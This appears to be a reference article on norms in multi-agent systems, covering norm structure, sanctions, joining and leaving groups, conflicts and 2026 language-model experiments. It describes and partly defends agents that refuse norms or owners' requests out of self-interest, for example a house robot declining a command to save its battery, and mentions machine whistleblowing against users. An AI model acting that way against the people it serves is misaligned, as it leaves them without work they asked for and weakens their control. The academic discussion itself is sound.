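# When an agent may refuse a norm that costs it too much: adjustable autonomy in norm-governed groups of agents

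## Norms, sanctions and the freedom to disobey

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (programs, robots, sometimes people) that share an environment and pursue their own goals. Designers often coordinate the group with norms. A norm is a rule about what certain agents must, may or must not do in certain situations, and the agents are able to break it. Examples are the speed limit for a driverless taxi and the confidentiality rule that a search agent accepts before it may access a private database.

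Agents join norm-governed groups because they benefit from membership. Eventually, a norm will require more of a member than usual, and a member that refuses may be fined, lose its reputation or have to leave. When may an agent refuse a norm because obeying it is too burdensome, and when should it, if refusal puts the benefits of membership at risk? Relevant research dates back to the agent designs of the late 1990s, and it has gained a new audience now that developers build agents from large language models and let them interact.

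### The parts of a norm

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, give a norm seven parts:

- The required goals are the states that somebody must bring about or, in a prohibition, avoid.
- The addressees are the agents responsible for those goals.
- The beneficiaries are the agents that gain when the addressees comply. A norm can do without them.
- The context is the situation that switches the norm on.
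- The exceptions are situations that release the addressees.
- The rewards follow compliance.
- The punishments follow violation.

On this definition, a norm must require something, address someone and have a context. The context and the exceptions must not overlap, because an agent could not then tell whether the norm applied. Punishments are optional. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004) observe in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* that some social codes carry none, and an agent may follow them for the social satisfaction alone.

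López y López and colleagues have described an exception both as a case where nobody may punish the addressee and as a case where the addressee has no duty. The difference matters for refusal, because an agent can refuse only a duty it has. From here on, "exception" means that the addressee has no duty.

Someone other than a norm's addressee has to punish violations of it. If students must pay for their university accommodation, for example, a second norm has to specify what the hall manager does about a student who refuses. López y López and colleagues call this second norm an enforcement norm. Its context is the violation of the original norm, and its required goals include every punishment attached to that norm.

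Other notations include different parts. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a norm as (*cond*; *Z*(φ); *d*; *san*), where *cond* is the condition that activates the norm, *Z* is *O* for an obligation or *F* for a prohibition, φ describes the behaviour in question, *d* is a deadline after which the norm lapses, and *san* is the sanction. This notation omits addressees and beneficiaries and adds the deadline.

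A violation is any behaviour contrary to a norm that applies. It can be accidental, as when an agent has never heard of the norm. An intentional violation is a refusal, which *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls disobedience. In one of its examples, a house robot has a norm to obey its owner's requests. The owner, who has already had two beers, asks for another, but the robot's battery is low and it drives to the charging station instead. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the owner asks for a sandwich and the robot refuses because its battery is empty and it cannot comply. Only the first robot, which has some charge left, can weigh the cost of complying and choose whether to do so.

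Slavkovik and colleagues also distinguish refusing a command from disobeying a norm. Norms are based on values or reasons, and designated mechanisms monitor for violations and punish them. A user who gives a command does not have to justify it and has few sanctions available if the machine refuses.

### Why designers leave norms breakable

The standard definition of a normative multi-agent system includes the freedom to disobey. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines it as a multi-agent system together with normative systems in which agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". The normative systems also specify how and how far the agents can change those norms. This definition requires the norms to be explicit rules but assumes nothing about how an agent works internally. *Introduction to the special issue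 on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) later reported a consensus definition from a workshop, which is less explicit about refusal and emphasizes mechanisms for communicating, creating, changing and enforcing norms and for deliberating about them.

If no agent can take a forbidden action, a designer can prove in advance that the system will never reach the unwanted state. Bench-Capon and Modgil grant this in *When and How to Violate Norms*, but give an example of how such strict prevention can do harm. Bollards at the entrance to a park keep vehicles out to protect the people inside. When somebody has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards also stop the ambulance. The designer's proof covered only the situations in the model, which did not include a heart attack.

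Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a norm that limits cars to 15 kilometres an hour on a road 10 kilometres long. The designer's overall objective is that no car should stay on the road for more than 35 minutes, but a car that obeys the norm needs 40, so cars can meet the objective only by disobeying. One of the remedies in the paper is to cut the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 so that more cars will speed.

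Norms can also conflict with one another. A smart speaker that records the planning of an attack may have a duty both to protect its user's confidentiality and to warn the public. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Whistleblowing and the machine* and add that an artificial agent has at least two masters, the organisation that produced it and the people who use it. An agent that belongs to several groups faces the same difficulty, because even if each group's rules are consistent in themselves, it may have to break a rule of one group to keep a rule of another.

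All this supports a narrower freedom to disobey than it might seem to. The ambulance driver would break the park's rule for the sake of the safety it protects, whereas a robot that refuses a norm to save its battery is looking after itself. López y López and colleagues defend this self-interested kind of refusal by arguing that agents in an open system represent people whose interests can conflict with the group's norms, and that an agent may prefer to take the punishment and pursue its goal. They accept the objection that norms exist to prevent conflicts and that disobedience brings those conflicts back. They also acknowledge a rival proposal to build socially responsible agents that put the society's goals before their own. They reply that agents must be able to choose their norms and their societies if they are to form open societies by themselves. This reply is most convincing where the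 agents have different owners and nobody can impose one design on all of them. In a closed system with a single owner, the rival proposal looks workable.

### Regimentation and sanctions

A designer who wants agents to keep a norm can make violation impossible, which is called regimentation, or leave violation possible and attach a sanction to it, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or expulsion. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum illustrate the difference with chess in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*. In an electronic game, a player cannot move a rook as if it were a bishop. They remark that a regimented norm "is just a fact" to the agent. In a live match, a player can make that move, and a referee has to notice and order the player to take it back. The live game is different even though the rules are the same, because a player might make an illegal move just to distract the opponent, and a player who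 never cheats can earn a trust that would mean nothing in the electronic game.

Regimentation gives certainty but can be very inconvenient. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose couriers must wait while the recipient opens each parcel and confirms that the contents are in order. Nobody would receive damaged goods, but every delivery would take longer and the recipient would always have to be at home.

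Sanctions require somebody to check for violations and somebody to react to them, and Grossi and colleagues treat both jobs as further norms. In their example, a national transplant organisation may not use racial data when it allocates organs. A second norm requires an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months, and a third imposes a fine on a hospital that breaks the ban. But inspectors can neglect their duties, so these norms may need enforcement too. The regress ends when the designer regiments the last layer, for instance by programming a referee that never fails, or when everyone accepts that violations at that level will go unpunished.

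Agents built from language models can check each other's compliance with norms. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), competing agents receive their norms in ordinary language in their prompts, and each can report the others. The simplest mechanism expels every agent that another agent reports, and an expelled agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

Regimentation takes options away from an agent, as Dell'Anna and colleagues put it, while a sanction leaves the options in place but reduces the agent's resources if it violates the norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish sanctions meant to compensate from those meant to deter. A library fine is compensation, since the reader pays for keeping the book and the library accepts this. A deterrent should leave an agent worse off for violating the norm, but it also discourages the violations that ought to happen. How strongly agents respond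 to either kind of sanction is an empirical question.

### What autonomy means

The word "autonomy" stands for several abilities in this literature, and an agent can have one of them without the rest.

An autonomous agent, in the most common sense, operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. Boella and colleagues take this definition from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. A warehouse robot that works alone all night is autonomous in this sense, even if its owner chose all its goals.

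For López y López and colleagues, an autonomous agent also needs motivations to choose its own goals. These are preferences that lead it to adopt or create goals and that determine how important each goal is. Its priorities can shift, so it may join a society to pursue an important goal and leave when that goal matters less to it.

Norm autonomy is an agent's ability to decide for itself whether to adopt and obey a norm. The warehouse robot has none if its builders regimented every rule. An agent with norm autonomy may still consider each norm it meets and decide to obey them all. To refuse a norm because of its cost, an agent needs both norm autonomy and something of its own to lose, such as a goal, a budget or battery charge.

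An agent has adjustable autonomy when the share of decisions it makes for itself can change while it runs. Boella and colleagues illustrate the idea with avatars, the figures that represent players in a virtual world. An avatar might make some decisions alone while its player is offline, including whether to comply with its community's norms. A player who is online might still leave routine compliance to the avatar, because people often break norms through distraction or ignorance and gain nothing by it.

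Many of the agents in this research are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent's program works with explicit beliefs about the world, desires for how the world should be, and intentions, which are the aims or plans the agent has committed to. Norms can be added to what the program reasons about. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys designs that include Kollingbaum and Norman's Normative Agent Architecture, which extends the BDI model in this way.

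### A cooperative of couriers

This example and its numbers are invented for this reference. Some delivery agents form a cooperative. Each day a member meets one stranded parcel, which it must deliver unless its battery is below 20 percent. The members are the norm's addressees, and the group is its beneficiary. The context is meeting a stranded parcel, the exception is a battery below 20 percent, and the required goal is that the parcel arrives. The punishments are a fine and, sometimes, expulsion. Costs and benefits are in the same unit throughout.

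| Fact about the cooperative | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of obeying on 86 percent of days | 1 unit |
| Cost of obeying on 9 percent of days | 6 units |
| Cost of obeying on 5 percent of days | 12 units |
| Average cost of obeying | 2 units |
| Worth of each delivery to the group | 9 units |
| Benefit of membership to a member | 5 units a day |
| Chance that the cooperative detects a refusal | one half |
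| Fine | 8 units |
| Detected refusals that lead to expulsion | one in ten |

Suppose a member meets its parcel on a 12-unit day with its battery at 60 percent. No exception applies. The member can deliver the parcel or refuse.

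## Joining a group, staying in it and leaving

A courier that had never joined the cooperative would have no delivery norm to refuse. Membership creates the duty and determines what the agent can lose by refusing. In 2004, López y López and colleagues modelled how an agent decides whether to join, stay in or leave a group. In the doctoral thesis *Social Power and Norms*, which contains an earlier version of the model, López y López (2003) notes that previous research looked at how groups select members, for instance by their capabilities. In this model, the agent instead decides whether the group is worth joining.

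### The joining condition

Before it joins, an agent works through the group's norms in four steps.

1. It collects the norms that name it as an addressee. The courier finds only the delivery norm.
2. It combines the required goals of those norms into its responsibilities. The courier's responsibility is that every stranded parcel it meets arrives.
3. It lists its contributions, which are the goals that other members must achieve for its benefit, plus the rewards for norms it keeps itself. The courier benefits from the other members' deliveries, and the cooperative pays no rewards.
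4. It compares both lists with its own goals, to find which goals membership would help and which it would hinder. Deliveries drain the battery that the courier needs for its own errands.

In the thesis, one goal benefits another if it is a step towards it, and hinders another if it conflicts with one of the steps. The agent joins if

imp(*M*, benefit(*G*, *C*)) ≥ imp(*M*, hinder(*G*, *R*))

where *M* stands for the agent's motivations, *G* for its current goals, *C* for the contributions and *R* for the responsibilities. The function "benefit" picks out the goals in *G* that the contributions help, "hinder" picks out the goals that the responsibilities get in the way of, and "imp" gives the importance of a set of goals as a whole number. In words, the goals that membership helps must matter at least as much to the agent as the goals that membership hinders. López y López and colleagues call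 this the social satisfaction condition. The courier receives 5 units a day and gives 2 on average. Since 5 ≥ 2, it joins.

An agent that joins a group adopts all the group's norms that are addressed to it. It may still disobey them, because it decides whether to obey a norm only when the norm applies, and its motivations may have changed by then. In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, López y López and colleagues describe adoption as a show of willingness to comply. A courier that refuses a parcel therefore goes back on a responsibility it has acknowledged, but it may have joined in good faith.

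### What the condition leaves out

The courier's average of 2 units is an addition to the model, which takes no account of how often a norm applies. Whether membership is worthwhile depends heavily on the period considered. On 14 percent of days, obeying costs 6 or 12 units, which is more than the 5 units the courier receives. If the courier tested the condition every morning on that day's figures, it would conclude on those days that it should not be a member. Over a year, membership is clearly worth having. A courier that joined because of the average has already accepted the bad days, so a single bad day does not give it a reason to leave.

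The importance of goals is a bigger gap. López y López and colleagues assume a function that supplies it and leave its derivation outside the scope of their paper. The thesis derives importance from the intensities of motivations, which are still assumed. A goal is as important as the strongest motivation behind it, and a set of goals is as important as its most important member. The method of combining goals can change whether an agent should join a group. Suppose a group would help one goal of importance 5 and hinder ten goals of importance 4. By the thesis's rule the agent should join, because 5 is more than 4. If it added up the importance of the goals instead, it would compare 5 with 40 and stay out. López y López mentions addition as an alternative but considers the choice irrelevant to the thesis, which only needs some way to compare goals.

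The agent also has to know the norms before it joins. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) considers a newcomer that knows several possible sets of norms but not which one is in force. The newcomer may be able to recognise the right set eventually however it behaves, or, in a harder case, only if it chooses its actions well. Either way, it learns by acting inside the system, which is too late for a decision about entry. A courier could still decide using probabilities. If the cooperative's norms cost either 2 or 7 units a day, and membership brings 5, joining is worthwhile on average as long as there is at least a 40 percent chance that the norms cost 2. The 2004 model does not include such a calculation, and Lopez y Lopez lists missing information about responsibilities and enforcement among the cases that the thesis cannot handle.

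Two of the formulas are looser than the text. The text says that the goals that benefit must be more important than the goals that suffer, but the formula has ≥, so an agent may also join a group when the two are equally important. The formula for collecting norms requires every collected norm to have the agent as an addressee, but it does not require the agent to collect all such norms, so an empty collection would satisfy it. Anyone who implements the model should follow the text in both places.

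### Reasons for staying

An agent stays as long as the social satisfaction condition holds. Suppose the courier's benefit falls from 5 units a day to 1, while its average cost remains 2. The condition then fails, but the courier may still stay, because López y López and colleagues treat any one of four ties to other members as a sufficient reason.

An agent may also have a reason to stay in a group because of unfinished commitments, meaning norms that it has decided to obey but has not yet fulfilled, as when a courier still has a parcel on board. The paper's formula for this should look for unfinished norms in the intersection of the norms that the agent intends to fulfil and the norms of the group, but the printed version uses their union. As printed, it gives a courier that owes a delivery to some other group a reason to stay in this one. The formula in the thesis avoids the problem by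 checking the group's own record of norms.

Reciprocity can also tie an agent to a group. It arises when another member has kept a norm that benefited the agent and that carried neither a punishment nor a reward. Ordinary deliveries in the cooperative don't count, because they are enforced by a fine, but a courier would owe gratitude to a colleague that recharged its battery under a purely social code. The 2004 formula does not account for whether the agent has returned the favour, so a single old favour could keep it in the group forever. The thesis has a narrower version, in which the helper must also have a current goal that the agent can further.

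An agent also stays when a member of its supportive group needs it. A supportive group consists of some of the members, who help each other without expecting anything in return. The model assumes that each agent can identify such a group but does not specify how the group forms.

The last tie is coercion, which applies only when the social satisfaction condition has failed. It requires that another member can hinder one of the agent's goals, that the agent would lose that goal by leaving, and that the goal matters at least as much as the goals its responsibilities hinder. If one member controls the only charging post near the courier's depot and threatens to lock out anyone who resigns, the courier may be better off staying in a cooperative that otherwise does it more harm than good.

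Lopez y Lopez's thesis traces the last three ties to circumstantial powers, which an agent has because of what it can do for or to another agent at that moment. For example, a student, Sanghee, is waiting at home for a package but wants to go shopping. Her neighbour Cora needs ingredients for a cake and has twisted her ankle. Cora can wait for the package and Sanghee can buy the ingredients, so each has something to offer the other. Sanghee's friend Angie never refuses her a favour. Alejandro is doing his homework on Sanghee's computer, so Sanghee could make him wait for the package by threatening to take the computer back. These powers disappear when the agents' goals change, for example when Alejandro finishes his homework.

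Institutional powers come from norms, such as an enforcement norm that entitles a manager to fine couriers. Lopez y Lopez argues that members recognise such authority as long as they want to remain members. On this account, whether a courier accepts the manager's authority depends on its reasons for staying in the cooperative. A courier that wants nothing more from the group and has no ties to it has no reason of its own to accept that authority.

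### Adopting a new norm

Groups issue new norms after their members have joined. López y López and colleagues give four conditions for an agent to adopt one:

- The agent recognises itself as an addressee.
- It has not already adopted the norm.
- A recognised authority of the group issued the norm.
- The agent has a reason for staying in the group.

The fourth condition requires the agent to decide for itself to adopt the norm, and its reason can be either its goals or its ties. Earlier researchers listed grounds for rejecting a norm, such as the issuer having no authority over the addressees or pursuing a personal interest. López y López and colleagues consider the second ground too strict. A businessman issues most of a firm's norms to make a profit, and the employees still adopt them as long as they want to keep their jobs. The issuer and the addressees can have different motives, provided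 there is some balance between their interests.

An agent's reasons for staying therefore largely determine whether it adopts a new norm, because it does not judge the norm separately. Suppose the cooperative issues a second norm that costs each member 4 units a day and brings it nothing. The courier would then give 6 units and receive 5. If it counts the new norm among the group's norms before it tests the social satisfaction condition, the condition fails, and without ties the courier has no reason to adopt the norm. If it tests the condition first, the condition still holds with the old figures of 5 and 2, and the courier adopts a norm that makes its membership a net loss. The formulas do not specify which step comes first. Counting the new norm first is the sensible order, since an authority could otherwise add one costly norm after another and the agent would notice only afterwards.

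Coercion is one of the ties, so an agent that stays under threat also meets the fourth condition. The paper calls the result autonomous norm adoption. The term is accurate in that the agent has weighed its options, but it gives little indication of whether the agent has consented. The thesis lists threats among the reasons to adopt norms, along with exchanges, favours, support and several forms of institutional authority. It also covers norms without an official issuer, such as agreements between two agents. One of its examples is a gang of armed robbers who accept their leader's orders although the leader does not share the loot equally.

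Agents built from language models may do much less weighing. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that, in a population of agents that act by completing patterns, newcomers will adopt the existing norms. An experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) fits this conjecture. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points over ten rounds. When the researchers scripted the history that the agents saw, favouritism towards an agent's own group was about zero under an egalitarian norm and negative under a counter-norm, on all fifteen models. The agents did what they had seen their group do, so apparent loyalty to companions may be imitation. But in the original version of the task, the agent that divided the points kept none of them, so it lost nothing by following the group, unlike a courier that adopts a delivery norm.

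### Debts that outlast membership

An agent joins a credit bureau to borrow money. Once it has the money, it has everything it joined for, so the social satisfaction condition fails. But López y López and colleagues say that the agent cannot leave until it has repaid, because the bureau has already lent the money and is relying on repayment. If leaving cancelled the debt, every borrower would do best to resign on the day the money arrived, and no bureau could afford to lend.

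The model's formulas do not quite guarantee this result. An agent has an unfinished commitment only if it has decided to obey the norm. A borrower that has decided against repaying has no such commitment, so it can leave the bureau unless it has some other tie. Once it leaves, it has no reason to repay, because agents in the thesis have no reason to obey the norms of a group they have left. Lopez y Lopez acknowledges this as a limitation, since some agents do continue to obey such norms.

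One remedy is to regiment the exit. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) describes a model of agent organisations in which agents play roles and commit to missions, which are sets of goals. An agent that gives up a role no longer has to take on the missions that come with it. By default, though, it cannot drop a mission it has already accepted but not yet accomplished. An agent may also be unable to give up its role because the group needs that role filled. In an example about writing a paper, the group must have exactly one editor and between one and five writers. While the group is responsible for the paper, the editor cannot leave, but one of several writers can. This approach needs a platform that controls the exit, and it cannot stop an agent's owner from switching the agent off.

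The alternative is to let the agent leave but keep its duty in force. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (Zitouni, Anda and colleagues, 2024) uses Symboleo, a formal language for contracts that has a category of surviving obligations, which remain in effect after a contract ends. One of the paper's sample contracts, for a sale of meat, binds both parties to confidentiality during and after the contract. *Survival*, a chapter on contract terms, explains that obligations to perform something under an agreement normally end with it unless the parties indicate otherwise. Courts cannot always tell which provisions the parties meant to survive, so the chapter recommends naming them in the agreement.

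The cooperative could do the same. Its norms could free a member who resigns from taking on new parcels, but still require it to deliver any parcel it has already met and pay any fine it already owes. The courier could not then avoid delivering its 12-unit parcel by resigning on the spot.

### When leaving is hard

Much of this research assumes that members can leave. *COIN@AAMAS2015* (Noriega and Sensoy, 2015), the proceedings of a workshop on norms and organisations in multi-agent systems, describes open systems as ones that agents may enter and leave at will. Human institutions are often less open. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to users who want to evade unjust rules, grades institutions by how voluntary entry is and how hard it is to leave. Members of a labour union can resign easily, although some workplaces effectively require membership. People may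 choose a profession freely, but leaving it can mean giving up years of training. Soldiers who enlisted by choice commit a serious offence if they desert. Online services that are nominally optional can be hard to leave because everyone else uses them.

Software agents can be in a similar position. A house robot belongs to its household because somebody bought it, and it cannot resign. The robot's owner can still use the joining condition to judge whether the arrangement is worthwhile, but the condition gives the robot no choice. Refusing a particular norm may be such an agent's only way to avoid a cost that a freer agent would avoid by leaving.

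The model gives a member that is free to leave little help in choosing another group. Suppose a second cooperative brings its members 4 units a day and costs them half a unit. Both cooperatives pass the joining condition, but the second leaves the courier with 3.5 units a day and the first with 3. Because each group simply passes or fails the condition, the result does not show the courier which to prefer. Lopez y Lopez lists the choice between alternative societies as a task for future research.

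*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines how much better one norm fits a value than another norm does, based on whether each norm leads to states the agent prefers. The calculation extends to sets of norms and sets of values, so an agent could use it to compare the rules of two groups as part of choosing between them. The agent would still have to supply its preferences over states and decide how much each value counts.

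## Deciding whether a norm applies

An agent can refuse only a duty it has, so it needs to establish whether a norm binds it before it considers what it would lose by obeying. The courier that reaches its parcel with its battery at 60 percent clearly has to deliver it, but other cases are less clear.

### From a rule to an obligation

The delivery norm is a general rule about any member and any stranded parcel. Detachment is the step from a general rule to an obligation for one agent at one time. Criado, Argente and colleagues build this step into a BDI agent in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*. In their notation, *D* is the type of norm (obligation, prohibition or permission), *A* is the condition that activates it, and *C* is what the addressee must bring about or avoid. When the agent's beliefs imply *A* for particular individuals, the agent creates a norm instance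 ⟨*D*, *C*′⟩, where *C*′ is *C* with those individuals filled in. If courier 7 meets stranded parcel 31, the instance obliges courier 7 to ensure that parcel 31 arrives.

Traditional deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, represents only detached obligations, not the norms they come from, as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) note in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. This handicaps an agent that may disobey, because if it stored only "courier 7 must deliver parcel 31", it could not work out which changes of circumstance would release it.

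Detachment becomes harder when an agent is about to violate a norm. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss Roderick Chisholm's puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Suppose the cooperative similarly requires a member that delivers a parcel to keep it off the noticeboard, and a member that does not deliver it to post its location there so that somebody else can fetch it. A courier has decided not to deliver. Factual detachment, one of the patterns of inference that Parent and van der Torre survey in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, starts from what the courier actually does and yields a duty to post the location. Deontic detachment starts from the courier's duty to deliver and yields a duty to post nothing. A courier that is going to refuse should use factual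 detachment, since otherwise nobody will come for the parcel. The missed delivery is still a violation even if the courier posts the location.

### Testing the delivery norm

The courier is an addressee if it is a member of the group. A recognised authority must also have issued the norm. This was already a condition of adopting the norm, but the courier must check it again whenever somebody announces a change. Suppose a depot manager tells the couriers that the exception now covers batteries below 25 percent. If the manager has no power to amend the norms, a courier at 22 percent still has to deliver.

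A norm applies only if its context also holds. A courier that hears about a stranded parcel three streets away has not encountered it, so the norm does not apply and the courier can drive home.

The exception depends on whether the battery charge is below 20 percent, and the courier can only estimate that from its gauge. Suppose the gauge reads 21 percent and can be wrong by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The true charge is then between 18 and 24 percent, and the chance that it is below 20 is one third. An agent of the kind that Criado and colleagues describe can represent this uncertainty, because each of its beliefs has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. But the courier either has a duty or does not, so the cooperative needs a rule for doubtful cases. If it grants the exception whenever the charge is more likely than not to be below 20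 percent, a courier that reads 21 must deliver and a courier that reads 19 is exempt, just as if the gauge were assumed to be exact. It would be simpler to write the norm in terms of the reading. Until the cooperative adopts a rule for doubtful cases or rewrites the norm, the doubt also lowers the penalty that a courier can expect for leaving the parcel.

It also matters when the battery is measured. Criado and colleagues treat a permission as an exception to a norm's activation, so it prevents an obligation from arising but does not end one that already exists. A courier that sets off at 24 percent and drops to 19 on the way would still have to deliver, unless the cooperative also lists a low battery among the conditions that end the obligation.

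The last test is whether the facts count as the kind of situation the norm covers. A parcel lying in the road is stranded. A parcel standing beside an open van while the driver buys coffee is harder to classify, and no sensor reading can settle it, because the doubt is about what "stranded" means. The courier's own answer is not final. Slavkovik and colleagues describe how the institution that monitors a norm assesses afterwards whether the facts counted as the norm's precondition, and resolves any conflict with other norms, before concluding that there was an obligation.

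### When norms conflict

An agent can meet every condition for two norms to apply and still be unable to keep both. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environment* (Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2007) calls this paralysis, because a norm-compliant agent will violate a norm whatever it does. The Normative Agent Architecture (NoA) is meant to keep agents working in this situation.

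In *Norm Refinement*, Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues describe a research facility that has promised to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids the facility to disclose the data and leaves no money for extra costs. One online service would do the analysis for free but requires its users to publish their data. Another keeps the data private but charges a high fee. Using either service would break a term of the contract.

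A NoA agent detects such conflicts by comparing each action it could take with its norms. An action is consistent if neither the action nor any of its effects is forbidden, and no effect undoes something the agent is obliged to achieve. The agent then classifies each obligation as strongly consistent if every way of fulfilling it is consistent, weakly consistent if at least one way is, and inconsistent if none is. The agent can fulfil a weakly consistent obligation without conflict by choosing a consistent way to do so.

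The architecture classifies conflicts by scope, meaning the set of actions or states that a norm covers. One norm's scope may lie inside another's (containment), or the two may partly overlap (intersection). In an indirect conflict, one norm concerns an action and the other concerns an effect of that action. For example, a courier robot faces an indirect conflict if the cooperative obliges it to hand over a parcel at the recipient's flat but the building's rules ban robots from the stairs.

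The scopes also indicate what to change. Suppose a robot can move block *a* or *b* from place *r* or *s* to place *u* or *v*, which makes eight possible moves. It must move *a* from *r*, and it may not move *a* at all. Both moves that would fulfil the obligation are forbidden, so the obligation is inconsistent. Kollingbaum and colleagues offer three repairs:

- Narrow the prohibition. If it covers only moves of *a* from *s*, the obligation becomes strongly consistent.
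- Widen the obligation. If any of the eight moves will do, the four moves of *b* are available, and the obligation becomes weakly consistent.
- Add a permission that overrides the prohibition. A permission for one of the two moves gives weak consistency, and a permission for both gives strong consistency.

To renegotiate, the research facility would ask the company to lift the confidentiality clause or to pay for the private service. Renegotiation lets the parties themselves decide what to give up, but it takes time and a willing partner. A courier outside a locked building at night needs a rule of priority that it can apply alone. Vasconcelos, Norman and Kollingbaum formalise two classic rules. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority prevails, and under *lex posterior*, the newer norm prevails. These rules can conflict, for instance when the older norm comes from the higher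 authority, so a group also has to rank its rules of priority.

A NoA agent labels the actions that would break a norm instead of discarding them. This preserves its norm autonomy, because it can still choose those actions. The labels help to distinguish two kinds of disobedience that look the same to an observer. If the building's ban prevails over the delivery norm, a courier that leaves the parcel at the door has not violated a norm. But if a porter would have carried the parcel upstairs, the courier could have met the obligation without breaking the ban. The obligation was then weakly consistent, and the conflict does not excuse the failure to deliver.

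### Norms addressed to a group

A group norm may bind a member without requiring that member to act. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, distinguish a norm's addressees from its actors, who must do what it requires, and its responsibles, who must see that it is done and take the blame if it is not. School attendance laws address children under 16, who are also the actors, but their parents are responsible. A removal company that contracts to move a household's belongings, including a piano, is both addressee and responsible, but a specialist subcontractor moves the piano.

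The duty to act and the responsibility can each fall on every member individually, on a representative, or on the group as a whole, which gives nine combinations. For example, each member of a conference's programme committee must return their own reviews and is solely responsible for them. A project team that must file a report after a meeting needs only one member to write it. A teacher may require a whole class to clean the room together and keep everyone in at break if they fail.

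Suppose three couriers come across the same parcel in a square, and the norm requires the members present to see that it arrives. Each courier sees two capable colleagues, expects one of them to take the parcel, and drives on, so nobody delivers it. The group has violated the norm, although no courier has refused it. Acting at random would not solve the problem. If each courier independently took the job with a probability of one half, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that nobody went, a 3 in 8 chance that exactly one did, and a 4 in 8 chance that two or three did.

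The punishment depends on who is responsible. Under individual responsibility each courier could owe the 8-unit fine, under representative responsibility only an appointed leader would, and under collective responsibility the fine could come out of a common fund. None of these arrangements determines which courier should go, but a tie-breaking rule would, such as one that assigns the parcel to the member with the fullest battery. A courier that drove on knowing it had the fullest battery would then be refusing the norm.

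### Unwritten norms

Newcomers often have to work out the norms from what others do. Criado and colleagues say that another agent may state the norm outright, and that otherwise the newcomer can watch which actions attract sanctions or rewards, copy the majority, or learn by trial which behaviour serves it best. Copying the majority is the least reliable way to identify a duty, since most couriers might take the same road only because it is short.

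In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer built from a language model joins debates among agents that all know a hidden norm of conversation. The newcomer infers what each agent believes the norm is, and rates that agent's teaching and enforcement of it separately as none, weak or strong. Enforcement includes correcting others and refusing to engage. The newcomer also records its earlier guesses and the gaps in its knowledge. Separating enforcement from ordinary behaviour is sensible, because a reprimand is better evidence of a norm than a habit is.

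An agent cannot always learn which norms are in force by watching. *Normative Multiagent Systems* gives an example in which a newcomer has to tell two candidate sets of norms apart. A producer makes one item at a time and serves its customers either in a fixed rotation or from a first-come, first-served queue. The newcomer can see only which other customers are waiting for the same producer. If every customer orders again as soon as it receives an item, both systems produce the same sequence of observations, so the newcomer can never tell them apart by watching alone. If it may cancel its order and place it again, it can find out, because it loses its place in a queue but keeps its turn in a rotation.

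The paper proves how hard it is to check a design for these properties:

| Question about the newcomer | Difficulty of answering it |
|---|---|
| Will it recognise the norms eventually, however it behaves? | Polynomial time |
| Can it recognise them if it behaves in the right way? | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the system and of the set of candidates. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. The weaker property is therefore harder to check. To refute the stronger property, an algorithm only has to find two endless histories under different norms that look the same to the newcomer, and it can search for them by running two systems side by side. To check the weaker property, it has to keep track of sets of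 histories that the newcomer cannot yet tell apart, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

In this model agents never take a forbidden action, so the newcomer sees only compliant behavior. Behavior in real groups is weaker evidence of a norm. If a new courier sees eight members deliver stranded parcels and two drive past, the two may be exempt or may have refused to comply, or there may be no norm. The courier would learn more from seeing one of the two fined than from the eight deliveries.

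### Language models as judges

Agents built from language models usually have to apply these tests to ordinary prose. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that models are much better at following stated norms than at noticing unstated ones.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, gave twelve models requests whose meaning depends on an unstated norm. For example, someone who asks for "the mug" wants the clean one when serving drinks but a dirty one when washing up. The researchers generated 9,000 scenes from 51 that they had tested on people. GPT-4.1 picked the right object in 57 percent of scenes when given only a description, 60 percent when a formal version of the scene was added, and 99.6 percent when the prompt also listed the norms. The averages for all twelve models were 44, 44 and 71 percent. Some of the errors made without the listed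 norms may be reasonable disagreements, since only 31 to 65 percent of people's responses, depending on the norm, picked the "right" object and nothing else.

Recognising a violation in a short story is easier. For *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) wrote 30 stories about five everyday norms, such as queuing and not littering, and turned each into a comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each version, averaging 95 percent correct on the text and 84 percent on the comic strips. They did better on stories about violations than on stories about compliance. They did worst, with a median accuracy of 75 percent, on stories in which somebody punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator. An agent that enforces norms on other enforcers would need to understand such cases.

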